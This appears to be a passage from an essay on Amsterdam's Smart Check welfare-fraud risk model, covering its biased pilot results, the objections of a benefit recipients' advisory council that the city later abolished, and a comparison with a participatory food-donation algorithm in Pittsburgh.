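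The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low for ordinary applicants. The cut-off suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A higher cut-off could have fixed this. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

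Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the false positive shares were 10 per cent for men and 12.2 per cent for women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The actual shares may have been different, but the pilot was too small to show whether a moderate gap was real. The measurements also depended on investigators' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

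The team wanted to keep testing for about another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates it had spent some €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for consultants. Caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased, took over the screening again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a choice.

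The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, in an entry titled *Researchworthiness* that was last changed in September 2025. The entry still contains the claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it picks cases better than staff do. Both claims date from before the pilot, and the entry does not give the pilot's results.

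### Objecting to the system itself

The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After three meetings and six months, the council withdrew. In a letter of March 2022, it urged the city to end the experiment because people's basic rights were at stake. The council also considered the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

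At that rate, 30 out of 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 72 people, two-thirds of whom had committed no fraud. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, so by its standard fewer of those flags would be wrong. But someone who thinks only fraud justifies a home visit would reject that standard.

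The council wrote its letter two months before the city ran its first bias test, so its objection cannot have rested on the results, and reweighting could not have answered it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, criticised the reweighting, warning that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still unfair to migrant women. His main objection was also more basic, as he doubted that a city may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

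People outside Amsterdam hold similar views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a right of appeal slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI but did not change their fundamental rejection of it. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* that Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling by governments.

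The methods in this field let participants give that answer only if someone lists it as an option. Otherwise, a welfare recipient who thinks the city should not score applicants at all can only choose the least bad score or leave, as the council did. If she leaves, the remaining participants look more favourable to the system than the people it affects.

This is less of a problem for food donations, because someone has to choose where the food goes. Amsterdam, however, did not have to score welfare applicants. It could have offered stakeholders a choice between Smart Check, caseworkers, random checks and no special investigations. De Zwart suggested instead using the technology to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

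Adding such options would not guarantee agreement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have accepted Smart Check. Taxpayers also have an interest in preventing incorrect payments. Stopping an algorithm does not end discrimination either. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal instead with the rising cost of living and the city's own distrust of people on benefits.

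### Who decides who counts

Amsterdam treated the Participation Council's view as advice and went ahead. The elected city council had little say either, since officials told it about Smart Check only in the month they planned to start the pilot. The openresearch.amsterdam page *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm but doesn't mention that it had asked the city to stop.

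The city also controls who sits on the advisory body. In January 2024 it abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to its published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members. The city executive appoints them and must consider their advice if it arrives on time, but need not follow it. Former members of the old council cannot join, which the city says is to give other people a turn. The two documents show that an operator can lawfully replace everyone it consults, but neither mentions Smart Check, so they are not evidence that the city was punishing its critics.

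In Pittsburgh, the influence of the operator, 412 Food Rescue, was easier to miss. It recruited participants through its own contact list, and its three employees held 46 per cent of the votes. The other participants agreed to that share, but the people who depend on the food had no opportunity to object.

### What participation changed

Even so, participation changed both systems. The Participation Council persuaded Amsterdam to use fewer characteristics in the model and to drop some that might introduce bias, including age. At 412 Food Rescue, employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized charities. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one employee wondered whether she had heard only from those who complained.

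This is a good reason to consult people about a system they might reject, as long as taking part does not count as consent. Amsterdam could also have let the council decide what to test. The city did not check whether the model was biased against people with children, and Lighthouse Reports found that it wrongly flagged parents at a higher rate. Van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, and a council with members like her might well have asked about single mothers before the pilot began.
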